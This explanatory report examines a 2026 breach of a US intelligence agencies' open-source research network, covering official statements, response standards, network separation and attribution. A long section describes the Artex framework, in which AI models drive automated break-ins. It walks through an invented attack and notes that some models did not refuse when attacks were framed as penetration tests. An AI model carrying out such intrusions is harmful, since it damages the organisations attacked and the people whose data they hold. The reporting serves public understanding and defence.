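| CIA official | *Washington Examiner*, 24 November, relayed by Inquisitr | "the issue has been resolved" | A disruption affected an unclassified network but no classified systems, and it is over | What "resolved" covers; whether hackers copied data |
| ODNI official | CNN and others, 24 November, relayed by Inquisitr | "no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems" | Important work continued and classified systems kept running | Whether hackers copied data; whether they are gone |
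| CyberScoop's source | Starks, 24 November | "no other systems are currently at risk" | The exposure was limited and involved no classified networks or information | Whether other systems were at risk earlier |
| AP's source | Cooper, 24 November | Paraphrase only | The breach involved no classified information and is resolved | Who resolved it, when and how |
| Nextgov's second source | DiMolfetta, 24 November | Paraphrase only | The disruption is resolved and did not affect classified systems | Whether hackers copied data |
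| New York Times' sources | The Straits Times, 24 November | Paraphrase only | Classified material was not in jeopardy; one person said the issue was resolved | What information the hackers compromised |
| CNN's sources | Webindia123, 25 November (India) | Paraphrase only | The breach affected no classified information | The full extent of the breach |
| Two Pentagon officials | Fox News, 24 November, relayed by Inquisitr | Paraphrase only | Hackers did not breach the Department of War | Whether this includes the NGA |
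| CIA press office | New York Times, CNN and CyberScoop, 24 November; New York Times again, 4 December | None | Declined to comment | Everything |
| NGA press office | New York Times, 24 November | None | Did not respond | Everything |

The ODNI official denied disruption, a narrower claim than it may seem. Security specialists usually distinguish three things an attack can damage: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (they cannot change it) and availability (the people who need it can use it). Disruption is a loss of availability. The official's statement would be true even if the hackers had copied everything in the breached system, as long as they left it running.

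The phrase "critical capabilities" narrows the ODNI official's statement further, because an agency could lose a useful research tool for a week and still say that its critical work had continued. The CIA official, however, described a disruption to "an unclassified network". Both officials can be right if the ODNI does not count that network as critical.

In the statement Inquisitr quoted, the CIA official claimed that the problem was over but did not identify the network or mention hackers or an investigation. A National Reconnaissance Office spokesman gave more detail about the 2025 incident at that agency. He told The Washington Times which website was involved and that federal law enforcement was investigating, then declined to say more.

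A hacker could read classified information without touching a classified system, because staff sometimes put secrets on an unclassified network by mistake, which security officers call a spill. The quoted CIA and ODNI officials spoke only of classified systems. CyberScoop's source ruled out a breach of either classified systems or classified information, and the AP and New York Times sources spoke of classified information or material. The only statements that address a possible spill therefore come from people whose positions are unknown.

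The Pentagon officials' denial seems to conflict with the New York Times report, because the NGA is part of their department. The officials may have meant only the department's own networks, while the NGA used a system that another agency ran. They may also have spoken before the newspaper added the NGA to its list that evening.

#### CNN's doubt

According to Inquisitr, CNN's Spanish-language site reported on 24 November that it was not yet known when the hack had happened or whether it was over. Inquisitr posted this at 6:07 p.m. Eastern time, more than an hour and a half after AP had quoted its source as saying the matter was resolved. Webindia123's summary of CNN's reporting, published about half an hour before Inquisitr's article, said the full extent of the breach was unclear but did not discuss whether the breach was over.

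CNN's doubt is therefore second-hand and does not contradict the other reports. Most likely, its sources did not know, or would not say, whether the agencies had resolved the breach. Still, the claim that it was resolved had weaker support than the claim about classified information, on which CNN's sources agreed with the sources in the other reports.

#### A possible date

Fox News gave a more precise date than other outlets, with several sources telling it that the CIA, the ODNI and the FBI were all breached on the same day in the previous week, Inquisitr reported. No other newsroom is known to have confirmed this from its own sources, and people often confuse the day of a break-in with the day someone noticed it. If Fox's sources meant the break-in, the agencies found and removed the hackers and declared the matter over in little more than a week at most. That is possible for a small intrusion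 caught early, but it would be fast for a network that several agencies share.

### What "resolved" should mean

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, publishes guidance on responding to computer intrusions, SP 800-61, last revised in April 2025. The guidance may not bind the agencies in this case, because it applies to "national security systems" only if the officials responsible for them adopt it. By law, a system is in that category if its use "involves intelligence activities", even when everything on it is unclassified. The guidance is still a good standard for judging the response, because any competent response has to do the work it describes.

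The previous edition, from 2012, described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. In 2025 NIST dropped the cycle and fitted the work into its general framework for managing cyber risk, though the individual tasks have changed little. NIST's reason was that organisations used to have few incidents and could usually recover within a day or two, but now have many and often need weeks or months to recover.

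During analysis, responders establish how and when the intruders got in and which computers and accounts they used. They save logs and copy disks before changing anything, because cleaning a computer also destroys evidence.

Responders then contain the breach by stopping the intruders from spreading or taking more. They might unplug a server, block the network addresses the hackers are using or suspend a stolen account. The timing is difficult because acting at once may close one way in but warn the hackers to use another that nobody has found. Responders can learn more by watching first, but this allows more theft.

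The next step is **eradication**. Responders remove the hackers' programs and any accounts the hackers created, repair the flaw that let them in, and replace every password and access key the hackers could have copied. Missing even one key could let the hackers back in with what looks like a normal login. In the invented port example, responders would replace the analyst's password and the key for the ship-tracking service.

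**Recovery.** Finally, they restore the system and check that it works. NIST advises checking backups before using them, because a backup made after the break-in may contain the hackers' tools. The organisation should declare the recovery complete only after meeting the criteria for it.

Containing a breach and confirming how far it spread take longer when agencies share a system, because each agency has to check its own computers that connect to it. One agency's assurance that its computers were not breached may be little evidence that another's were not.

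| Task | What officials have confirmed | What other sources added |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Nothing about the way in, the dates or the amount of data | Starks's source called the exposure limited |
| Containment | Implied by the CIA official's "resolved"; no details | Starks's source said no other systems were at risk |
| Eradication | Implied by "resolved"; no details | Nothing specific |
| Recovery | The CIA official implied that the disruption had ended | DiMolfetta's second source said the same |
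| Notifying Congress and affected people | Nothing | Nothing |
| Review and improvements | Nothing | Nothing |

The CIA official who called the "issue" "resolved" may have meant only that the disruption mentioned in the previous sentence was over and the network worked again. The official could also have meant that the agencies had finished every task in the table, but this is unlikely because other reporting indicates that the investigation continued after the statement. The New York Times wrote on the same day that investigators did not know who was responsible. By 4 December, officials had grown more confident about who was responsible after investigating the breaches, according to a New York Post account that Inquisitr relayed.

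The most plausible meaning is that the agencies had shut the hackers out but were still working out what had happened. This is normal about a week after discovering a breach, and it would explain why several people described the breach as over while nobody could say what it had exposed.

Hackers can remain in a system after defenders think they have removed them. After the November 2014 breach of its email system, the State Department took the system offline for repairs. Three months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the department still had not removed the hackers, who kept changing their tools as defenders found the old ones. Nobody has reported anything similar about the 2026 breach, but the agencies had had less than three months to check.

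### Who has to tell Congress

People who speak anonymously to newspapers face no legal consequences for getting the facts wrong, but knowingly lying in a formal notice to Congress is a crime. Three sets of rules could require such a notice here, and each depends on how the agencies judge the breach.

The National Security Act of 1947, in its current form, requires the director of national intelligence and the heads of the intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. They must report any "significant intelligence failure" in writing, give the relevant facts and explain why it matters. The Act sets no fixed number of days for making the report.

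It is debatable whether this breach counts as a significant failure. A 2011 ODNI directive's examples of such failures include a large loss of classified information and a serious compromise of a collection system. If the officials are right that classified systems were untouched, the first example does not apply. The second might, because an open-source system also collects information, but an agency could reasonably answer that losing web pages and satellite pictures that anyone can buy is not a serious compromise. The general duty to keep the committees informed is broader, and an agency that used this distinction to justify saying nothing would risk a dispute with the people who approve its budget.

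The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 sets a stricter deadline. An agency must notify several committees, including those that oversee government operations and homeland security, within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a "major incident" has occurred. If the agencies reached this conclusion by the day the story broke, the deadline passed on 1 December at the latest.

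The White House budget office defines a major incident as one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Unauthorised access to the personal information of 100,000 or more people also counts, even if the hackers did not copy the data. A single purchased data set could cover more people than that.

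These definitions may apply differently to intelligence agencies. For systems vital to an intelligence agency's mission, the 2014 law transfers much of the budget office's authority over security policy to the director of national intelligence, who also heads ODNI, one of the breached agencies.

The same law separately requires agencies to notify Congress of a data breach within 30 days of discovering it. For this breach, the 30 days would end on 24 December at the latest. Most agencies have to notify a long list of committees, while an intelligence agency notifies only the "appropriate" ones. The head of an intelligence agency can also delay telling the people whose data was exposed, including any analysts, if telling them would endanger national security or hinder repairs.

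In January 2022, President Biden ordered agencies to report known or suspected compromises of national security systems to the director of the National Security Agency, who oversees the protection of such systems across the government.

No notice to any committee appears in the coverage, but this is weak evidence that none was given. The intelligence committees do most of their work in private, and none of these laws requires an agency to publish what it tells them. The FBI's notice to Congress about its surveillance system did become public, so any notice about this breach may as well.

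### How classified networks stay apart

The usual design of classified systems supports the officials' claim that they were untouched. Agencies build these systems to withstand intrusion and generally do not connect them to the internet, according to a Washington Post report relayed by KIRO 7's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). A hacker who takes over an internet-facing system therefore generally does not gain access to classified ones.

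The government runs separate networks for different levels of secrecy. The Department of Defense has a network for secret information called SIPRNet. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs JWICS, which many other agencies also use, for top-secret intelligence. Each network has its own computers, accounts and connections. An analyst who works at three levels may have three computers, or one screen that switches between networks. The top-secret computers are kept in guarded rooms, and visitors leave their phones outside.

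Separate networks sometimes share the same long-distance cables, where encryption keeps them apart. Devices at each end encrypt everything before it leaves the building, so someone who taps the cable gets only scrambled data.

#### The guarded crossing

Total separation would make the networks much less useful. The port analyst may want to compare her satellite pictures with a secret report, so she needs to move the pictures onto a classified network. Agencies allow this through transfer points called cross-domain solutions or guards.

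For traffic from an unclassified network to a classified one, the guard may include a data diode, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. On a fibre-optic cable, for example, the unclassified side has a light source and the classified side has only a detector, so it cannot send anything back.

Ordinary internet software would fail on such a link because it needs the receiver to confirm that each piece of a file has arrived. Engineers solve this by putting a computer on each side. The lower one receives the file in the usual way, then sends it across without waiting for confirmation, adding extra data that the upper one can use to repair small errors. If too much is lost, the upper computer cannot request it again, so someone on the lower side has to resend the file.

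The guard also inspects the files it carries. It may accept only a few file types, check that each file follows the rules for its type, scan it for known malicious code and rebuild it in a simpler form. For instance, it can turn a satellite picture into a plain grid of coloured dots and then back into a picture file, which usually destroys any program hidden inside.

Traffic going down to a less classified network is more dangerous, since it could carry secrets out. Guards check the classification labels and search the text for forbidden terms, and a person often has to approve the release.

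#### Why the claim is plausible

To steal classified files using the breached system, the hackers would have had to get a harmful file through the guard, make it run on a computer they could not see, and send the results back out. The last step is the hardest, because even a program that worked perfectly on the classified side could not send anything out without a return path.

Nation states have the patience for such operations, but they usually plan them for a particular target. Lin told reporters cited by Constantin that users of AI tools give up depth for speed. If these intruders did the same, they are even less likely to have worked their way slowly into a classified network. No report in the twelve days after the story broke, including the New York Times' longer account of 4 December, contradicted the officials on this point.

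To confirm that no classified system was affected, investigators would still need to establish when the break-in happened and review everything that moved from the system to classified networks after that date. An official who makes this claim may be relying on such a review, or only on the fact that the networks are separate. The public statements do not make clear which.

### What separation cannot rule out

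Separating networks protects better against outsiders who come in over the internet than against problems that authorised people carry across themselves. The following problems are general limits of separated networks, and no report mentions any of them in connection with this breach.

The best-known failure began in 2008, when someone plugged an infected USB stick into a US military laptop in the Middle East. The program on it spread across both unclassified and classified networks. No hacker had to defeat a guard, because staff used USB sticks as a quicker way to move files. William Lynn, then the deputy secretary of defense, disclosed the case in 2010 and called it the most significant breach of US military computers to date. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but did not say that it had obtained any secrets. The military banned USB sticks for more than a year.

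#### Altered data

An intruder who can read a database may also be able to change it. Suppose hackers moved one ship's recorded positions by 200 kilometres for a week in March, and the port analyst then sent the file up to a classified network. The guard would check that the file was a proper table with dates and coordinates, but it could not detect that the positions were wrong.

None of the officials addressed integrity, meaning whether anyone altered the data. The statement that classified systems were unaffected could be accurate in the usual sense, that no secrets leaked, even if a classified report contains a false fact that came from altered data. The agencies could check for changes by comparing their stored data with the seller's originals, but there may be nothing to compare for web pages that their owners have since deleted.

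A hacker would need to understand the analysts' work well to alter the data effectively, and random changes would probably look like errors. Analysts would also have to copy the altered data to classified systems. The ODNI's plan to copy less commercial data to those systems would reduce this risk, although its stated reasons were about cost and access.

#### Reused passwords

People reuse passwords, and security staff cannot fully prevent it. If hackers stole passwords from the breached system, one of those passwords might also work for an account on a classified network.

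This danger is limited because the login pages for classified networks are not on the internet, so the hackers could not try the password from there. Classified networks also commonly require a physical card or token, and their computers are in locked rooms. Stolen passwords are much more useful against other unclassified systems, such as staff email, a contractor's website or an analyst's private accounts. CyberScoop's source said that no other systems were "currently" at risk. Whether that was true would have depended partly on whether the agencies had already replaced the passwords, which nobody has said.

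#### Knowledge about staff

Anyone who wants to get into a separated network needs an authorized user's help, whether or not that user knows they are giving it. A list of users would show a foreign intelligence service whom to approach, and the users' search histories would suggest what to talk about. The port analyst might get a convincing invitation to a shipping conference from someone who seems to share her interest in dredging.

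Changing passwords does not undo the exposure of staff names. The agencies can warn the staff concerned, watch for unusual approaches to them and move a few to other work, but they first have to know whose names the hackers saw.

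## Was an AI hacking tool used, and what does it do?

Several people familiar with the breach believe the hackers used Artex, a program that lets AI models carry out much of a break-in. They are probably right, but no agency has said so publicly, and nobody has published technical evidence from the breached system.

### How strong is the claim?

The New York Times and Nextgov both reported this belief on 24 November. Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI*, an entry in an online list of AI incidents, repeats Nextgov's version. By 4 December, officials were telling the New York Times that the attacks had used Artex, as Constantin reported. None of them publicly explained how they knew.

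The FBI came closest to confirming the use of an AI hacking tool on 5 December, when it published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public announcement that uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The bureau wrote that hackers had used AI since at least October in campaigns against targets including government and law enforcement, and that recent attacks had involved Artex. It did not name the CIA, the ODNI or the NGA.

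The name "Artex" warrants caution because people now use it for several similar tools, of which Artex is the best known, according to ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026). A source who said "Artex" to a reporter may have meant any of them. Investigators may also have been quick to attribute any fast, automated attack to Artex, because the FBI had issued an alert about it eleven days before the breach became public.

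It is also unclear what "used" means. The hackers could have had Artex search for a way in and done the rest by hand, or had it carry out the whole breach.

Two things support the claim. Two newsrooms reported the same tool, and officials still named it after ten more days of investigation. Artex also suits this kind of target. The FBI found it good at getting into systems, such as supplier portals and old services, that receive less security attention than an organisation's main ones. An unclassified research network linked to the web and to data sellers could be one of these, although nobody has said how well the agencies protected theirs.

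### A testing tool that anyone could copy

The most detailed official account of Artex is the FBI's alert of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026, FLASH-20261113-001). In penetration testing, an organisation lets specialists attack its systems so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. The work is slow and repetitive, which makes it attractive to automate.

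A developer using the name Autumn-27 released Artex in July 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. He said the tool was for authorised tests within agreed limits. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the Wall Street Journal identified him as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. Greig dates the release to August, but the FBI dates it to July and says malicious use began by August at the latest.

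In September, Artex won a simulated-attack contest run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), which summarises research by the security company Wiz. Traces of it appeared in attacks on South Korean banks later that month and on Japanese companies in October.

Hackers did not have to change much to use Artex against other people's systems, because penetration testers and criminals look for the same flaws in the same ways. The difference is that penetration testers have the owner's permission, which a program cannot easily check.

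On 8 October the developer said that malicious users had abused his tool, denied responsibility for their crimes and withdrew the code. Other programmers had copied it by then, and the FBI also found a commercial version called ARTEX PRO.

Some of these copies are dangerous to their users. One contained a backdoor, a hidden way for someone else to get in, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked* (Jungco, 2026) reports that researchers have also found security flaws in Artex itself. If the hackers who breached the open-source system used a copy with such a weakness, a third party could have seen what they took.

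Several organisations have tried to measure how far Artex has spread. The FBI published two of the figures below, and IntelFusions relayed Wiz's. The others come from BriefTea's *Hackers are using AI tool Artex to break into the CIA*, a news summary that cites the security company Infrawatch, and from an article that the incident response company Arete published with its *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*.

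| Measure | Number | Source and date | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars, which users give to projects that interest them | 1,500–2,000 | FBI, for the first ten weeks | Shows interest, not use |
| Copies made on GitHub | Over 12,000 | Wiz, by 8 October | Many people copy code and never run it |
| Control consoles visible on the internet | Over 1,600 | FBI, early November | Includes any legitimate testers; misses hidden consoles |
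| Internet addresses that may host Artex | About 4,100 | Arete, after 13 November | Includes unconfirmed cases |
| Different versions online | Over 130 | Infrawatch, by 26 November | One version can have many users |

A control console is the web page from which an operator runs the program. According to Greig, the FBI took its count of consoles from the internet-scanning company Censys and thought the real number was probably much higher because many consoles sit behind firewalls. One operator can run several consoles, so the count does not mean there were 1,600 groups of hackers. The first two figures are also an unusual combination, because GitHub projects usually have more stars than copies. Interest may have surged shortly before the developer withdrew the code, or one of the counts may be wrong.

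### How an attack with Artex works

Artex relies on an outside AI model, sending it questions and turning the answers into actions. Programmers call this kind of software a harness. Without one, a model can describe an attack but cannot run a program, see the result or remember what it has already tried. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compared the model to a car's engine and the software around it to the body, frame and wheels, according to *What is ARTEX*, KJLH radio's copy of the ABC News explainer.

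Artex lets the operator choose the model, and it works with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family, were the most common on the consoles that attackers controlled. The FBI said this was because they were capable, cost little and showed no sign of refusing when the user presented the attack as a penetration test.

Suppose a hacker wants a shipping company's customer database. The steps in this invented example follow the accounts by the FBI and Wiz.

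The hacker enters the company's name and describes the goal in plain language. The planner, an AI agent that directs the operation, then queries the model for the first step.

**Looking around.** Worker agents run standard scanning programs to list the company's websites, login pages and other services reachable from the internet. In the attacks Wiz studied, the agent spent its first minutes downloading the public code and documentation of the application it was about to attack.

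Each result goes into a **shared map** of the company's computers, accounts and weaknesses. The planner checks this map before choosing the next step, so one worker's discovery changes what the others do. Here the map shows a forgotten website for suppliers that runs old software.

To get in, the workers try known flaws that the owner has not fixed, weak or leaked passwords, and pages that don't check who is requesting them. When an attempt fails, the agent changes it slightly or tries something else. The agent gets in through the old supplier website, which has a flaw the company could have fixed two years ago.

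Once inside, the agent sets up a way to return, searches for passwords and access keys, and tests what each one opens. In one real case, attackers using Artex listed more than 110,000 users, computers and other entries in an organisation's internal directory. Attackers using it have also looked for machines without a particular brand of security software. In the invented case, a password left in a file on the supplier website also opens the backup server, which holds a copy of the customer database.

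The agent copies the database to a computer the hacker controls. The hacker may have done nothing since typing the goal.

The cycle of planning, attempting and recording the result repeats until the agent reaches the goal or the operator stops it. Ordinary defences can still break the cycle. The FBI observed attempts to reach the servers that manage all of a network's accounts, and noted that security software had blocked them.

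If Artex got into the open-source intelligence system this way, it would probably have looked for account data early, because passwords and keys would have given it more access. An agent with a narrower goal, such as copying one database, might have ignored everything else.

### Who uses Artex

A day after the breach became public, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the tool to speed up their existing work of mapping networks, attacking passwords and exploiting flaws in websites. In Microsoft's naming scheme, two of them, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, are Chinese state groups, and another two, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, are North Korean. The remaining two have "Storm" numbers, which Microsoft gives to groups it is still studying. Storm-0940 is aligned with the Chinese state, according to IntelFusions. Storm-3358 is after money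 and began using Artex against financial companies in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026).

Salt Typhoon is the best known of the six. US agencies believe it broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024, according to Greig's (2026) article *Microsoft*. With that record, the group probably doesn't need Artex to break into a network, but the tool lets it try more of them.

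Other companies have reported similar cases. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign that combined Artex with DeepSeek and another commercial model to attack several high-value targets. Amazon found that separate groups linked to China were stealing access keys for AI services, according to Greig's article on the FBI alert. The groups used the stolen keys to run AI models that searched for more keys. Because the victims are billed for this use, the hackers have almost no running costs.

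Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with its security subsidiary Mandiant and published on 30 October, gives advice on repairing the damage from intrusions with Artex and similar tools. In the subtitle of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, Google wrote that such activity "crosses a significant threshold". The company called the change an "inflection point" (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns*). Google also reported that hackers had used an AI tool in an intrusion in the US aerospace sector (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says*).

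All these companies sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry. The FBI's alert draws heavily on research by private companies, so it is not fully independent confirmation of their findings. Still, several competitors with access to different victims' networks describe much the same tool and behaviour, and it is unlikely that they all invented it.

The damage figures are less settled. In the alert, the FBI described an attack through ConnectWise, a company that sells IT management software, which "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) printed a version on 19 November that mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to those systems. An attempted sign-in can fail, so the later wording does not establish how many customers' systems the hackers reached. Both versions include the other large case, in which attacks on South Korean financial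 institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

With so many different users, Artex on its own says little about who broke into the open-source system.

### Speed, scale and stealth

The FBI wrote that some intrusions with Artex had gone from the first targeting of an organisation to privileged access in under three hours. Privileged access means the rights of an administrator, who can change settings, create accounts and often read everything. Microsoft, quoted by Greig, said that Artex could go from targeting to privileged access "in a matter of minutes". These are fast cases, and neither source says how long a typical attack with Artex takes or how often attacks fail.

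Three hours still gives defenders very little time to respond. If an alarm goes off at 2 a.m. and a security analyst first looks at it at 8 a.m., the hackers may have had administrator access since 5 a.m. The FBI therefore advised organisations to have software automatically cut off stolen accounts and infected machines, and to have people review the decision afterwards.

Scale may matter even more than speed. Suppose one organisation in 100 has a flaw that a given hacker can exploit. A hacker who can examine five a week will wait about 20 weeks, on average, for a success. With a tool that examines 500 a week, the same hacker can expect five successes a week with no more skill. The FBI warned that Artex lets small groups run several campaigns at once, and *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) described round-the-clock attacks that overwhelm defenders.

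A campaign in early 2026, before the release of Artex, had the same strengths and weaknesses. According to Arete, which cites Amazon, an attacker used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attacker relied on weak or reused passwords and could not get further into networks whose owners had installed security updates and restricted access properly. AI made a moderately skilled attacker much more productive but did not provide the skill to get through good defences.

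Microsoft found no new attack techniques in Artex either, and Meyers told ABC News that hackers have exploited the same holes for years. In principle, organisations can protect themselves by fixing known problems, but they now have less time to do so before someone notices them.

#### Does speed make hackers easier to catch?

Joe Lin of Twenty said hackers who use these tools give up stealth and depth for speed. For example, an agent that tries hundreds of pages and passwords within minutes sets off alarms. The FBI also described Artex's traffic as noisy. Microsoft said that, by default, the program does nothing to hide.

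*Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a different view from Amazon executives, who said that attackers can move quickly and still blend in, even when their tools leave recognisable traces. The two views may describe different stages of an attack. Searching for a way in is easy to notice because most attempts fail. Once attackers have a working password or access key, they look like a member of staff or one of the organisation's own programs, and a few hundred file requests may not stand out on a network where analysts make thousands of searches.

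Lin knows the field, but his company sells its own hacking services, so he has a reason to describe free tools as crude. Operators can also partly control the trade-off he describes. They could tell the agents to work slowly, change addresses often and stop after a few failures, which would draw less attention but lose much of the speed that makes the tool attractive. Depth may also depend on the AI model, which operators choose. A more capable model could make the same harness better at finding valuable files.

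Nobody has said which AI model, if any, the hackers used against the open-source system. Lin's argument fits the claim by CyberScoop's source that the exposure was limited. Amazon's argument suggests it could have been wider, because hackers who got into an analyst's account early on could have read a lot without setting off another alarm.

### What logs would show

Investigators with good logs could probably tell whether an AI agent did most of the work. They would look for a combination of speed and judgement. The following invented entries cover eight seconds:

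- 02:14:07: an attempt to open a restricted page fails
- 02:14:09: a slightly altered attempt also fails
- 02:14:12: a different approach works and opens a file that contains a password
- 02:14:15: the intruder logs in to another server with that password

A simple attack script could send requests this quickly, but it would work through a fixed list and could not make use of an unexpected password. A person could, but would need more than three seconds to read the file, choose a server and log in. An AI agent can work at this speed and use a password it has just found. The FBI named the same characteristics in its December announcement: faster decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and the use of newly discovered passwords or keys.

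One such episode is weak evidence of AI, because a skilled person can write a script in advance to handle the most likely discoveries. Hours of sensible reactions to dozens of surprises, with no pauses, would be much harder to explain without AI.

Showing that the agent was Artex takes more evidence, since similar tools behave in much the same way.

| Possible sign of Artex | Why it helps | Why it could mislead |
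|---|---|---|
| The word "artex" in the label that a program sends with each web request | Names the tool directly | Hackers can remove the label, or add it to mislead investigators |
| File names that contain "artex" or follow a numbered pattern | May survive on a victim's computer after the attack | Copies of the tool can use other names |
| New accounts that appear within seconds | Too fast for someone typing by hand | Other automated tools can do this too |
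| A burst of varied requests, with repeated changes to one technique | Microsoft considers behaviour the most reliable and lasting sign | Other AI agents also work like this |

The best evidence may be outside the victim's network. An Artex console could hold the operator's original instruction, the agents' plans and their results. If investigators seized or copied the console used in the breach, they could see what the hackers had asked for and how much they had left to the program. The company that provided the AI model might also have records of the prompts Artex had sent. Hackers could avoid creating those records by running an open model on their own computers.

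Any logs from the breached system could also show how far the hackers went beyond automated scanning. A fast, noisy search followed by two weeks of slow, selective reading would suggest that Artex had found a way in and people had then chosen what to read. The agencies may already know whether this happened. They have not published the timing or type of activity, though they could do so without revealing what the analysts were working on.

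## Were hackers tied to China responsible?

Hackers tied to China were probably responsible, but outsiders cannot check this. On 4 December, unnamed US officials told the New York Times they were quite confident that hackers affiliated with China had broken into the system. The evidence they described fits China-linked hackers well, but most of it would also fit other suspects, including North Korean hackers. The officials did not say whether the Chinese government had ordered the break-in.

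### From "initial signs" to "quite confident"

On 24 November, two people told the New York Times that some initial signs, including the use of Artex, suggested China "may be behind it", according to The Straits Times. Ten days later, the New York Times said hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible" for several intrusions, in a passage quoted by Political Wire.

The officials seem to have been surer about this system than about the others, though nobody explained why. According to Inquisitr, they were "quite confident" that China-linked hackers had breached the open-source system, while officials and outside experts thought such hackers had "likely" attacked the FBI's crime database.

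In written assessments, US intelligence analysts use "likely" for a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%. They also rate their confidence in a judgement, usually as low, moderate or high. "Quite confident" is not one of these standard terms, so readers cannot tell from it whether the agencies have finished a formal assessment or a few officials were giving their own opinion.

By 6 December, no US agency had publicly named a culprit. Pavithran pointed out in *US agency breaches raise alarm* that the FBI, in its alert of 13 November, did not connect Artex to the breaches of government agencies or blame China for them. The FBI did not name the three spy agencies in its announcement of 5 December. Constantin, writing the next day, still relied on the officials who had spoken to the New York Times. President Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us", but he was speaking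 about espionage in general.

The agencies may have good reasons to wait before making a public accusation. They would be asked how they know, and answering could reveal a secret source. They may also be less sure than the officials who spoke to the press.

### What the evidence can support

According to YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of AI breach of CIA, FBI and USDA* (2026), the officials cited the hackers' tool, Artex, the kind of agencies they had attacked, and further forensic details. SpyCloud, a Texas security company, added a study of a server that the hackers appeared to rent.

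#### The use of Artex

The New York Post, in a report relayed by Inquisitr, called the use of Artex in three attacks on US agencies a major sign that China was involved. The tool's author is Chinese, but anyone could copy it, and North Korean groups and criminals use it too.

Two or three of the six groups Microsoft named have ties to China, depending on which account is right. YAC News described two of the six as criminal gangs, one of them based in Cambodia, but IntelFusions described one of the groups with a "Storm" number as aligned with the Chinese state.

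Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, gave the best reason to take the tool seriously as a clue. He told the New York Times that when a better way to hack appears, China's security services are "often some of the first hackers to deploy it". A campaign by Vapor Panda, a group that CrowdStrike considers China-backed, supports his claim. By the end of October, the group had used Artex to compromise 140 sensitive targets in 11 days, as Kapko (2026) reported in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*. It had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries.

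Early use of a tool is weaker evidence of who was responsible once the tool is widespread. Researchers found 8,427 Artex control consoles exposed on the internet, and 7,596 of them (about 90%) first appeared after the developer withdrew the code in October, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Even if some groups run several consoles, the number of possible suspects had clearly grown.

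The value of Artex as evidence therefore depends on when the hackers broke in, which the agencies have not said. In August, its use would have pointed fairly strongly to the kind of early adopter Cary described, but by mid-November thousands of people could have been running it.

Finding Artex may be only modest evidence of a link to China. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose China-linked groups carry out half of all serious attacks on US intelligence networks and use Artex in 30% of theirs, while other attackers use it in 15% of theirs. Finding Artex would then raise the probability that a China-linked group was responsible from 50% to 67%. If both used it equally often, the probability would stay at 50%.

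#### The choice of targets

An intelligence network is an obvious target for China's spies. According to YAC News, Cary said that China's security services keep long target lists that include well-defended agencies. But Russia, Iran and North Korea would also like to know what US analysts are studying. The choice of target mainly makes criminals less likely suspects, because they would find it harder to make money from search histories than from customer databases.

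The target is weak evidence of who was responsible if the hackers did not choose it. A tool like Artex can search hundreds of organisations for weaknesses, and its operator may learn only afterwards that one of them serves the CIA. The New York Times left open whether the hackers had gone beyond opportunistic probing.

Officials and researchers told the newspaper that so many successful break-ins at once were unusual for Chinese operators, YAC News reported. The officials said AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. That is plausible, but the explanation would apply equally to any other group with the same tool.

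#### The other forensic details

The officials did not describe these details publicly, although they could be the strongest evidence. Investigators might have found a hacking program that only one group is known to use, or a server that the group had used in an earlier attack. They might also have compared the break-in with intercepted messages or an informant's account. Such evidence would explain both the officials' confidence and the agencies' silence, but nobody has said that it exists.

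Simpler traces are weaker evidence of who carried out the breach. Greig reported that Microsoft found Artex users change their internet addresses and the labels their programs send. Chinese text in Artex's files would show only that a Chinese developer wrote them.

Hackers also sometimes plant false clues. The program used to disrupt computers at the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained imitations of North Korean code, but in 2020 the US Justice Department charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A group that wanted to implicate China in 2026 could have chosen Artex because it was free and already associated with Chinese hackers.

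#### The rented server

SpyCloud found that activity on the server matched the working day in China, according to YAC News. People who hack for a salary tend to keep office hours, so analysts often plot activity by hour, look for a block of about nine hours and work out which time zones would put it in the daytime.

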